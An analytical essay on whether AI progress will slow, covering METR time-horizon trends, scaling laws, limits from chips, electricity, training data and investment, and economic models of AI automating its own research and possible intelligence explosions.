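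METR published results on harder tasks on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers. On coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested.

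A doubling every 3.6 months is growth of about tenfold a year, the same pace that *METR Time Horizons* had calculated early in the year. So growth had not yet slowed as predicted, nor had it sped up further. The headline figures of 16 hours in March and 27 in November can't be compared directly, because the first is a lower bound and the two come from different tasks. Connecting them would imply a doubling time of more than ten months, which shows how easily a new set of tasks can create an apparent bend.

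The level is also less certain than the precise figure suggests, because most of the human times for the new tasks are estimates (Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*). People rarely agree to spend a week on a test, so this problem will get worse as horizons grow.

METR also tried tasks that need judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to use. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff considered none of them useful. The designs did improve, from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" for newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5, by METR's rating. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. There are too few such tasks to fit a trend, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on this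 kind of work to remain hard to establish.

AI could therefore improve exponentially on checkable tasks, which suit reinforcement learning best, while improving slowly at choosing a research direction. Newsroom America also reports that OpenAI found the same gap in its own data, where models did worse on the work employees gave them than on METR's original tasks.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to measure that gap. Using data from OpenAI and Google, he compared the lengths of real tasks that models complete 80% of the time with lengths extrapolated from METR's chart. The extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Faisal reports that the real-task lengths were only about 16 and 9 minutes. Naam based the extrapolations on ECI scores, so some of the difference may come from converting those scores to task lengths, but the difference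 is too large to dismiss.

He also found that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations did. This could be an early sign of a slowdown on real work, but it covers only four months. Employees probably also give models harder tasks as they improve, which would hold the measured horizon down. METR gives every model the same tasks, so its results are better for measuring change, though they are less informative about usefulness.

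### Whether trends usually last

If the data cannot show a bend in advance, we could instead ask how long trends of this kind usually last. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a May 2026 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, accepts that every exponential eventually flattens but denies that this helps much in predicting when. Alexander lists forecasters who predicted bends that did not come. The United Nations repeatedly and wrongly predicted that falling birth rates would level off, as energy forecasters did for the growth of solar power. He puts Ge and colleagues first on his list.

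He chose these cases because they are striking mistakes, so they do not show how often such forecasts fail. He also gives a counterexample, the airspeed record, which rose through several generations of engines and then stopped at about 3,500 km/h. He thinks the best way to predict a bend is to understand the process behind the trend. For AI, this means studying the supply of data centres, the pace of new algorithms and how far AI speeds up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers the last of these.

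For people who reject all such models, Alexander recommends Lindy's law, the rule that something of unknown lifespan will last about as long again as it has lasted so far. He dates the current era of AI to 2019, so he expects about seven more years. He puts the chance that the trend lasts less than another two years at 22%. This follows from a Pareto distribution, in which a trend that has lasted t years continues for at least s more with probability

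(t / (t + s))^a

With t = 7, s = 2 and a = 1, the probability that the trend lasts another two years is 7/9, or 78%. The result depends heavily on the exponent a. When a is 1, the median remaining time is seven years but the mean is infinite. A mean of seven years requires a = 2, which raises the chance of an end within two years from 22% to 40%. Nobody knows the right value for trends in AI, and Alexander wonders what a Pareto distribution would mean here.

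The estimate also depends on the starting date, which Alexander says should be the last time the trend changed shape. Horizons have been doubling in about four months or less only since roughly 2024, so in late 2026 that pace is about two and a half years old. With a = 1, the chance that it changes within two years is about 44%. The change could be a speedup or a slowdown, because the rule only concerns how long a trend keeps its shape.

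Lindy's law also assumes that trends do not age. It works badly for people, since someone who has lived to 100 will not live to 200. AI progress may age too, because it has relied on spending that grows much faster than the economy and cannot do so forever. Most people also hear about a trend only after it has gone on for a while, a selection effect that makes them more likely than chance to encounter it late.

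Alexander argues that anyone who says AI will never reach some worrying level has the burden of either explaining their model of the process or accepting Lindy's law. This is reasonable, but anyone who extends METR's line for another five years has the same burden. Lindy's law gives a fair chance of a change in the trend within two years, so it is weak support for either side.

### Which observations would count as a bend

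Suppose METR keeps its November 2026 tasks, adds enough longer ones, and measures the best public model again a year later. Starting from 27 hours, the main possibilities are:

| Pattern from November 2026 | Horizon in November 2027 |
|---|---|
| Each doubling comes 10% faster than the last | about 390 hours |
| Doubling every 3.6 months | about 270 hours |
| Return to doubling every 207 days | about 90 hours |
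| S-curve with its inflection point in November 2026 | about 50 hours |

A single result could not distinguish the first two rows, since a measured horizon may be off by a factor of two, but it could probably distinguish the second from the last. Results from several successive models would be much better evidence. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also had too little data on one of its benchmarks, with about a year of results from before reasoning models, and so had little statistical power to detect a break there.

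The doubling time is a better early sign of a bend than the absolute gain. On a logistic curve, the doubling time lengthens from the start, while the hours gained per month keep rising until the inflection point. By the time the horizon reaches a quarter of the ceiling, the percentage growth rate has fallen by a quarter. A doubling time that started at 3.6 months would then be about 4.8 months, and it would be 7.2 months at the inflection point.

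A doubling time of about seven months could mean either a return to the pace of 2019 to 2024 or an S-curve at its inflection point. Results from later models would distinguish the two, because a logistic curve can at most double after its inflection point. If the horizon doubled twice more, the curve could not have been at its inflection point. Ge and colleagues' inflection date of June 2025 fails this test, since the horizon rose from about 100 minutes to 14 and a half hours by February 2026, or roughly three doublings.

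Horizons could flatten even if ability kept improving at the same pace. This happens if the tasks run out, as they did in spring 2026. It would also happen if companies kept their best models to themselves, because METR's update covers only public models. A real slowdown should appear on a fixed set of tasks, many of them longer than the best model's horizon, and at both 50% and 80% success rates. For judgement tasks, METR would first have to collect enough results to establish a trend.

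## Limits on computing power, electricity, data and money

A slowdown in AI progress may become visible only after it has happened, but its possible causes are easier to watch in advance, because companies order chips, sign electricity contracts and raise money months or years before they use them to train a model. If one of these inputs ran short, progress could slow even if researchers kept having good ideas. How much it slowed would depend on how much each extra unit of that input improves AI ability.

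### Scaling laws

In its simplest form, a scaling law is

error = floor + k C^(-s)

For a language model, the error is the average loss per token. C is training compute, the total number of calculations used to train the model. The floor is the error that remains however large C gets, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The rest is the reducible error, and s sets how quickly it falls as C grows.

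In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI measured an s of about 0.05. To halve the reducible error at that rate, compute has to rise by a factor of

2^(1/s) = 2^20, or about a million

Kaplan and colleagues fitted their formula without a floor. Two years later Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind included one, and their results imply that the error above the floor shrinks with an s of about 0.15. Halving that error takes about 90 times the compute. The two fits can look almost the same over the range of models trained so far, because a fast fall towards a floor initially looks like a slow fall towards zero.

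Progress need not be slow even if s is 0.05. The compute used to train notable models has grown roughly 4.3-fold a year since 2010, according to Our World in Data, and at that rate a million-fold increase takes nine and a half years. Effective compute, which also accounts for better algorithms, grows faster. If it grows tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, a million-fold increase takes six years, and the reducible error falls by 11% a year for as long as that growth rate holds.

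A small fall in the loss can also add a large practical ability. The loss is an average over all tokens, most of which are easy to predict, such as the end of a common word. Much of an improvement may come from the few tokens that depend on a fact or a correct step of reasoning. Errors compound over long tasks. If a model has a 1% risk of ruining the task at each step, it has an even chance of getting through 69 steps. If the risk falls to 0.5%, it has the same chance of getting through 138. Scaling laws predict the loss, and nobody has an equally reliable formula for the risk of ruining a task. Genewein and colleagues add that scaling laws have predicted well over limited ranges, but that simple ones sometimes break down.

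### Five fields that needed exponentially more computing power

Neil Thompson, Shuning Ge and Gabriel Manso looked at what computing power had achieved outside language models in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022). They studied chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the search for oil, and found that computing power explained between 49% and 94% of the improvement. In each field, exponential growth in computing power had produced roughly linear gains:

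performance = a + b log C

Every tenfold increase in C adds the same amount. Harris's *Summary* of Thorstad's paper lists this result as one reason to think that intelligence grows more slowly than hardware.

How slow a linear gain is depends on the unit used to measure it. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Similarly, small errors in a weather forecast's starting data grow exponentially, so each extra day of useful forecast requires shrinking those errors by a constant factor. But a farmer may value the sixth day as much as the fifth.

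The result is better evidence about what happens when computing power grows more slowly. Under this formula, steady gains require C to grow exponentially. If C takes twice as long to increase tenfold, the gain per year halves. The supply of chips therefore matters a lot, even if there is no sign of a ceiling.

### Chips

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's sales data (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). There are hints of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant. Epoch AI notes that they may reflect a lull between generations of chips, since Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips in the quarter that ended in July 2026.

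The total stock of AI computing power grew faster than this for a while, by about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, Epoch AI estimates. The stock's growth rate eventually falls to that of purchases, and this seems to be happening, as Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the latest yearly growth at 2.6-fold.

The leading AI companies have partly escaped this limit by taking a larger share of the world's computing power. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. A company that started with a tenth of the world's stock and grew fourfold a year, while the total grew 2.6-fold, would own all of it in a little over five years. Its growth would have to slow towards the industry's well before then.

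According to Epoch AI, shortages of high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, rather than of processors, held back AI chip production in 2025. High-bandwidth memory is the fast memory that sits next to an AI processor, and advanced packaging is the process that joins them. Manufacturers can expand memory and packaging capacity, but new factories take years to build.

AI chips also bring in about a third of the revenue of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced processors, according to Morgan (2026), in *AI Chips Drive Around A Third Of TSMC Revenues*. If TSMC made only AI chips, its output of them would only roughly triple, so growth of 2.5-fold a year soon requires new factories as well as better chips. Supply can still jump in the short run. Broadcom, which produces Google's AI chips, doubled the computing power it shipped between two quarters of 2026, partly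 because it switched to a more powerful chip.

### Electricity

The record for computing power at a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, by Epoch AI's count, which is growth of about 3.3-fold a year. The record for electrical capacity has doubled every ten months, or grown about 2.3-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The largest sites therefore get roughly 40% more computing power out of each watt every year.

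The International Energy Agency expects electricity use to grow much more slowly. Its *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026 projects that data centres of all kinds will use 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030 under governments' stated policies, about double the 485 they used in 2025. AI accounts for about three quarters of the increase. *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026), Asianet Newsable's report on the outlook, attributes delays to slow grid connections and shortages of power equipment, memory and chip packaging. In Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland, companies plan far more data centres than the grids can now support, and the agency does not expect all of them to be built.

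Three quarters of the increase is about 390 terawatt-hours a year, or 44 gigawatts of constant demand. If AI used an average of 10 gigawatts in 2025, adding this would bring it to 54 in 2030, which is growth of 40% a year. If each watt also provided 40% more computing power every year, AI's total computing power would roughly double each year. That is slower than the present 2.5-fold annual growth, but still fast and exponential.

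The starting figure is uncertain. In January 2026 Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimated that all the AI chips sold so far would draw more than 10 gigawatts, not counting the rest of the data centre. By July, Epoch AI put AI's demand at tens of gigawatts, about as much as New York state uses. Growth may therefore already be outpacing the agency's projection. If so, either the projection is too low or growth will soon slow sharply. Some companies avoid waiting for a grid connection by generating their own power, as Elon Musk's xAI did with gas turbines in Memphis, but turbines are also in short supply.

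### Data

Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that public text written by people provides about 300 trillion tokens good enough to train on, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate allows for training on the same text several times. They expected developers to use up this supply between 2026 and 2032.

Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models, released in April 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens. Training datasets double in size every eight months, according to Space War's *Training compute for notable AI models is doubling roughly every five months* (2026), citing Stanford University's 2025 AI Index. At that pace, a dataset of 36 trillion tokens in April 2025 would reach 300 trillion around the spring of 2027.

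The text lasts longer if developers use it economically. Hoffmann and colleagues split the scaling law into two terms, one for the model's number of adjustable weights N and one for its number of training tokens D:

loss = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" found that a fixed amount of compute produces the best model when there are about 20 tokens of training text per weight. At that ratio, 300 trillion tokens are enough for a model with 15 trillion weights, and training it would take about 3 × 10^28 calculations. That is roughly 30 times the estimate for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the highest in Our World in Data's chart. Developers often train smaller models on more text than this ratio suggests, because small models are cheaper to run, and this uses up the stock of text sooner.

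If D stops growing, the last term in the formula stops shrinking. Making models larger would still lower the loss at first, but by less and less, until it levelled off slightly above the original floor. Progress would then follow an S-curve, with a ceiling caused by running out of one input.

Models can produce some of the missing data themselves. In 2024, however, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of models, each on the output of the last, and found that rare patterns disappeared first and the text then degenerated. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed the same year that this did not happen if the original human text stayed in the training data. These results also apply only to unfiltered output. When a program can check proofs or test code, developers can discard the failures and train only on the proofs and code that pass.

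Genewein and colleagues think that data that models generate by acting in simulations and the real world could replace scarce human data relatively smoothly. They also think it plausible that reasoning models already help to make better training data for their successors. Their case is most convincing for mathematics and programming. Nobody can automatically check a historical argument or a plan for a school, so a shortage of human text could slow progress in such fields while models continued to improve quickly at mathematics.

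### Money

Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent company Alphabet, Meta and Oracle pay for most of the data centres. Their combined capital spending rose from about $97 billion in 2020 to more than $400 billion in 2025. IEEE ComSoc's *The AI Infrastructure Build-Out* cites an investment firm's projection of about $800 billion for 2026, against about $707 billion of cash from their operations. In June 2026 Epoch AI found that by the third quarter the five were on course to be spending more than they took in. Once they do, further growth in spending depends on lenders and shareholders.

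AI revenue is smaller but growing very quickly. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) calculates that the combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, extrapolated from recent months, rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August. Anthropic's share was about $65 billion. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) puts the company's spending on computing power at that time at close to $40 billion a year, up from $433 million in 2023. Anthropic takes in more than it spends on computing power, though it has many other costs.

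The comparison looks worse for the industry as a whole. If equipment lasts five years, $800 billion of it loses $160 billion in value each year, which is more than the combined yearly revenue of the two companies. This somewhat overstates the problem, since some of the equipment serves advertising, search and ordinary cloud customers. Revenue would also cover the yearly loss if it tripled once more, but if it stopped growing, much of the spending would be hard to justify.

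Spending on AI cannot keep growing this fast for long. Epoch AI found that investment in AI data centres, hardware and networks made up 1.4% of American economic output in the first quarter of 2026, twice its share before the boom. Three more doublings would bring it to 11%.

Investors became more doubtful in the autumn of 2026. The PHLX index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026), from the website 24/7 Wall St. Reuters reported in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) that investors were worried about financing, returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data centre construction.

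Lower share prices make it more expensive for companies to raise money for their next order of chips, though they do not cancel existing orders. In August, Campbell Hutcheson of Epoch AI cited Anthropic's expansion to argue that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. His conclusion is less certain now because share prices have fallen since he wrote.

Even if spending on chips fell sharply, the total stock of computing power would keep growing for a while. When yearly purchases grow 2.5-fold, about 60% of all the computing power ever sold is less than a year old. If purchases then halved, the stock would still grow by about 30% over the next year, before subtracting any chips that wore out.

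### The falling cost of a given ability

Total spending is rising, but the cost of reaching a given level of performance is falling. David Roodman and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI found that this cost fell by about 47% a quarter over three years, or about 13-fold a year. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that this is four times as fast as the fall in the cost of DNA sequencing and 18 times as fast as the fall for lithium batteries. Epoch AI has given a range of 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the ability measured.

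Some of the decline in prices comes from competition. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that better chips and algorithms alone cut the cost of the computing needed for a given job at least fourfold a year, even if investment doesn't grow. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. Even if the best models stopped improving, their abilities would still become available to many more people.

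A task that models have only just become able to do is often expensive at first because it requires very long reasoning, but Epoch AI finds that its cost then falls quickly. Lower costs don't in themselves give models new abilities, but they help developers with a fixed budget, who can run more experiments, generate more training data or let a model make more attempts at a hard problem.

The number of AI agents that the world's chips can run is also growing faster than the chips' computing power. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, attributes much of the gap between that 4.6-fold growth and the 2.6-fold growth in computing power to features that a count of calculations leaves out, such as memory and the connections between chips. To write each token, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives the example of Kimi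 K2.6, a Chinese model with a trillion weights. A rack of 72 Nvidia chips needs almost a millisecond to read them all once. The rack can use each reading to write a token for hundreds of users at once, so faster memory and better sharing of each reading among users can raise output even when the chips calculate no faster.

Li estimates that the AI chips shipped through 2027 could run 30 to 170 million agents at once on frontier models, or almost 2 billion on cheaper ones. Demand may outgrow this supply. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the capacity to run a fixed model was growing 3.4-fold a year, while token use was growing about tenfold. If supply keeps falling behind, prices will eventually rise, which would push many users to smaller models. Higher prices would also make training and research more expensive for AI companies, because they could sell the same computing power to customers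 instead.

### Epoch AI's 2024 forecast for 2030

In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (August 2024), Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated how large a training run each of four constraints would allow by 2030. Training GPT-4 had taken about 2 × 10^25 calculations.

| Constraint | Largest training run in 2030 (median) | Multiple of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 2 × 10^29 | 10,000 |
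| Chips | 9 × 10^29 | about 50,000 |
| Data, including images and video | 2 × 10^30 | about 80,000 |
| Delays within the training run | 3 × 10^31 | about 1,000,000 |

The last constraint exists because a model learns through a long series of updates, each of which can start only after the previous one finishes. Adding chips cannot shorten the time per update below a certain point. Sevilla and colleagues concluded that training compute could keep growing about fourfold a year until 2030 if companies were willing to spend hundreds of billions of dollars.

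Their estimates of the physical limits have been accurate so far. They expected single sites of 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030, and a site that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, already has about 1.1 gigawatts. They also named packaging and high-bandwidth memory as the main constraints on chip production, which was correct for 2025.

The largest training runs have grown more slowly than the forecast allowed. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, took about 9.4 × 10^26 calculations to train, by the estimate in Our World in Data's chart. That is 47 times as many as GPT-4, or threefold growth a year, whereas fourfold growth a year would have led to about 2.6 × 10^27. Growth has recently been even slower. xAI's Grok 4 set the previous record of about 5 × 10^26 in July 2025, and the record nearly doubled over the next 14 months. However, about half of the notable models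 have no estimate, and many of those are among the newest and most capable.

A shortage of electricity or chips probably did not cause this. The New Carlisle site has the computing power of about 700,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. If each performs 10^15 calculations a second and training uses 40% of that, the site could do 2.4 × 10^27 calculations in 100 days, more than twice as many as GPT-6 Astra needed. Companies seem to have preferred to use much of their computing power for experiments and paying customers. To reach 2 × 10^29 calculations by the end of 2030, the largest training run would now have to grow about 3.5-fold every year.

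### Which limit comes first

Chips are already a limit because demand still exceeds supply, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Electricity could replace them as the main constraint later in the decade if grid connections stay slow. Human-written text may run short at about the same time, but a shortage would mainly affect pre-training, and the text has partial substitutes. Money is the hardest limit to predict because investors can change their minds within months, while factories and power lines limit growth gradually.

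The table compares how long effective compute would take to grow a thousandfold in different cases. In every row, algorithms improve threefold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate.

| Case | Yearly growth of computing power | Yearly growth of effective compute | Time for a thousandfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| The past decade's trend continues | 3.75-fold | 11-fold | 2.9 years |
| Chip sales keep growing as they have since 2024 | 2.5-fold | 7.5-fold | 3.4 years |
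| Electricity follows the International Energy Agency's path | 2-fold | 6-fold | 3.9 years |
| Spending stops growing, but chips keep improving | 1.5-fold | 4.5-fold | 4.6 years |
| Computing power stops growing | none | 3-fold | 6.3 years |

Growth is exponential in all five cases. If ability rises by a fixed amount for every tenfold increase in effective compute, progress with flat spending would be about 60% as fast as on the old trend. A shortage of one input is therefore much more likely to slow AI progress than to stop it. Progress would stop only if algorithms also stopped improving.

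The lower rows are probably too optimistic, because researchers need computing power to test new algorithms. If computing power stopped growing, the threefold yearly improvement might not last, unless AI systems could take over enough of the research to make up for the experiments that researchers couldn't run.

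## How AI that does AI research could speed up progress

Until recently, people did all AI research, and research effort grew only as fast as companies could hire staff and buy chips. If AI systems do the research, each improvement in AI also adds to research effort. Good and Yudkowsky expected this feedback to cause an intelligence explosion, and Plebe and Perconti left it out of their model.

### Closing the loop

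In Jones's equation, the growth rate of a technology is c R^a A^(-b), where A is its level (here, the efficiency of AI software) and R is research effort. The returns parameter r is a/b. Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to A. Substituting A for R gives

growth rate of A = c A^(a-b)

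Growth speeds up only if a is greater than b, that is, if r is above 1. If b is 1 and a is 1.2, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.2, making growth about 15% faster. With b still at 1 and a at 0.7, each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2^(-0.3), making growth about 19% slower. Each case in the table starts at the 2.5-fold yearly gain that Tadepalli estimated for recent AI models.

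| | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling of efficiency | 10 months | 9 months | 8 months |
| Tenth doubling | 65 months | 9 months | 2.4 months |
| All ten doublings | 25 years | 7.5 years | 4 years |

The first doubling takes about the same time in all three columns, so an observer could hardly tell the cases apart at the start. The value of r determines whether growth speeds up or slows down, and the difference between a and b determines how quickly that happens. With a = 0.6 and b = 0.5, r is still 1.2, but each doubling speeds up growth by only 7%.

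With a = 1.2 and b = 1, efficiency becomes infinite on paper after about five and a half years. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an essay published by the research group Forethought, shows that this can happen only if the generation time, meaning the time for one trip around the loop, shrinks towards zero. If designing, training and testing a new model always takes at least a month, say, growth can still be faster than exponential, because each model can improve on the last by a larger factor. But efficiency then never becomes infinite, and the faster-than-exponential growth probably ends once developers cannot shorten the generation time any further.

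The essay also points out that this model describes an explosion of labour more than of intelligence, since the AI researchers become more numerous but no cleverer. It treats the model as something of a lower bound because AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

### Computing power for experiments

Researchers need chips to test their ideas as well as to run AI assistants. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used only about a tenth of its research computing power in 2024 for the final training runs of its models, and most of the rest for experiments. A simple way to include this is to write research effort as

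R = L^m C^(1-m)

where L is research labour, C is the computing power available for experiments, and m is a number between 0 and 1 that measures the importance of labour. If C stays fixed and L grows in proportion to A, then

growth rate of A = c A^(ma-b)

Growth now speeds up only if ma is greater than b, or equivalently, if m times r is above 1. When labour and computing power matter equally, m is one half and r has to be above 2. The highest central estimate of r for AI models was 1.89, so none of the central estimates would be high enough. But m may be smaller than one half. Cunningham and colleagues explain that an efficient company should spend a share m of its research budget on labour, and Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing a leading model. With m at one third, r would have to be above 3.

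Even this formula may overstate the speed-up, because it assumes that enough labour can always make up for a shortage of chips. With m at one half, a hundredfold increase in labour raises research effort tenfold. In reality, labour may be a poor substitute for chips. If a project spends half its time on thinking and half on waiting for experiments, AI that does the thinking ten times faster cuts the project's length to 55% of the original. AI that does it a hundred times faster cuts it to 50.5%. The experiments still take as long, so no amount of extra labour can more than double the pace, and an AI workforce would soon have far more ideas than it could test.

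In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how well labour and computing power substitute for each other. They fitted two models to data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. The two inputs were good substitutes in the simpler model but poor substitutes in the other, which allowed for experiments growing as the leading AI models did. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, now call those findings inconclusive. They suggest that a laboratory could give its teams random amounts of labour and computing power and compare the results. An easier option is to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the chips, or both.

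Computing power for training could be another bottleneck. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that better pre-training algorithms cut the computing power needed by a factor of about 2.5 each year at the scale of the leading models, but only 1.5 at small scale. Some inventions may work well only in very large training runs. If so, AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips could keep finding better algorithms they couldn't use. But developers may have found so many algorithms that need large runs because they expected to have more chips each year. If the supply stopped growing, they would have a reason to look for algorithms that work without larger runs.

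A shortage of chips might not last. Forethought's researchers have studied the software loop in most detail, in reports such as *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* adds two wider loops. In the first, AI also designs better chips, and in the second it speeds up chip production as well. If AI increased the supply of chips as fast as it increased research labour, C would grow in step with L, and the condition would again be r above 1. These wider loops are slower because they require building factories.

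### More AI researchers and better ones

Tadepalli's model of October 2026 separates AI's capability, the share of research tasks it can do at all, from its efficiency, the amount of work it does on those tasks per unit of computing power. He separates them because treating AI labour as a single quantity implies that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. He thinks it is implausible that any number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

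He finds that an explosion requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks almost instantly, but the project can go no faster than people can do the rest. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks, and the total amount of labour stops growing.

Tadepalli used METR's time horizons to estimate capability. He assumed that AI can do every research task shorter than its horizon, and that research tasks vary in length as METR's test tasks do. On these assumptions, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that still requires people. He counted only the horizon growth that came from better software. The estimated return was 3.45 for capability, compared with 1.07 for efficiency, and both have to be above 1.

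When he varied all his inputs within plausible ranges, 49% of 200,000 simulations produced an explosion. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of them. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85% of the fastest fifth. He does not regard the 49% as a probability, because the data are too uncertain and come from the past.

The estimate for capability looks too high. If each doubling of the horizon automates 60% of the remaining work, three doublings leave only 6% for people. At the pace METR reported in November 2026, three doublings take less than a year. METR's tidy test tasks probably include too little of the slow, poorly defined work in a research laboratory. The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects people to keep the essential but hard-to-specify work that falls between tasks. He thinks people would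 remain a bottleneck even if AI automated every task that somebody can write down.

Tadepalli also leaves out computing power for experiments and training. If experiments mattered as much as labour, his return for efficiency would fall from 1.07 to about 0.54, well below the threshold.

### Cotra's calculation

Another approach is to start from an observed speed-up and work out how much labour AI must have supplied. In November 2026 METR reported that AI ability at Anthropic had improved about twice as fast over the past year as over the year before, and that AI itself was probably the main reason the faster pace was continuing. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, calculated what METR's findings implied for Anthropic's researchers.

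Cotra starts from effective compute, which grows through larger training runs and better algorithms. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year, two in total. If total progress doubles to four units while training runs grow as before, algorithms have to contribute three units, three times as much as before. If algorithms had contributed two thirds of the earlier progress, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. She uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and how much of it came from AI.

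Next she assumes that labour and computing power for experiments are equally important, as in the formula above with m at one half. Research effort then rises with the square root of labour, so making algorithms improve two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Finally, faster progress uses up easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more labour every month. Her rough estimate for the present is ten times as much labour, though she says much more or much less is plausible.

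She uses "a tenfold gain" to mean something like every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside the company. Replacing each researcher with a team of ten would achieve less, because people working in parallel duplicate work and have to coordinate.

The result depends heavily on the square root. The starting gain is 8- to 27-fold if labour accounts for only a third of research effort, as the budget figures suggest, and about three- to fivefold if it accounts for two thirds. If labour and chips substitute for each other as poorly as in the example of the project that spends half its time waiting, no amount of labour could have made algorithms improve more than twice as fast.

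The allowance for easy ideas running out also deserves a check. Suppose that algorithms used to improve threefold a year, that a is 1, and that labour and chips matter equally. The labour gain needed to sustain the faster pace, compared with what the old pace would have required at the same date, is then:

| Pace of algorithms | r | At the start | After six months | After a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
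| Twice as fast | 2 | 4-fold | 7-fold | 12-fold |
| Twice as fast | 1 | 4-fold | 12-fold | 36-fold |
| Three times as fast | 2 | 9-fold | 27-fold | 81-fold |
| Three times as fast | 1 | 9-fold | 81-fold | 729-fold |

Cotra's tenfold gain fits the first two rows but is far too small for the last two. A 729-fold gain in labour is hard to believe. If algorithms did improve three times as fast for a year, either returns to research were much better than an r of 1 implies, or part of the speed-up had causes other than AI labour, such as a new training method that made progress easier.

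Independent estimates of the labour gain vary widely. Anthropic's staff informally told METR that they get about 12 times as much done with the company's internal models, which is close to Cotra's figure. But Cunningham and colleagues thought an earlier figure from Anthropic's staff, a fourfold gain, was very likely too high. In July 2026, Thomas Kwa wrote in *Notes*, METR's collection of informal research updates, that the amount of code Anthropic's staff merge each day had risen eightfold. From this he concluded that, under standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone had plausibly made individual researchers more than twice as productive.

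Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Her calculation supports the claim that AI has already made researchers much faster, but it doesn't show that the gain will compound, because even a tenfold gain in labour can happen once and then fade.

### From ability to labour to effort

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, has written several of the main papers on intelligence explosions. In *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), written a week after METR's report, he says the findings are strong evidence that AI will soon fully automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. To explain why, he divides the loop into three stages.

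In the first link, more capable AI supplies more research labour. Davidson now thinks this link is much stronger than he used to, because a moderate rise in ability produced a large rise in labour. The extra labour then has to raise total research effort, which also depends on chips. Since progress doubled without any faster growth in computing power, he rules out the severe bottlenecks that some economists had predicted. One example is the half-waiting project, which could never have produced the gain in algorithms that Cotra calculates. But he still thinks a shortage of chips could limit progress somewhat later, and that this was always the more plausible version of the argument.

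In the last stage, research effort makes AI more capable, and Davidson raised his estimate of this link only a little. Some of the recent speed-up came from reinforcement learning, which made progress easier for a given amount of effort. A sceptic who attributes more of the speed-up to reinforcement learning must attribute less to AI labour, but must also accept that the returns to research are better. Davidson concludes that it "still could go either way".

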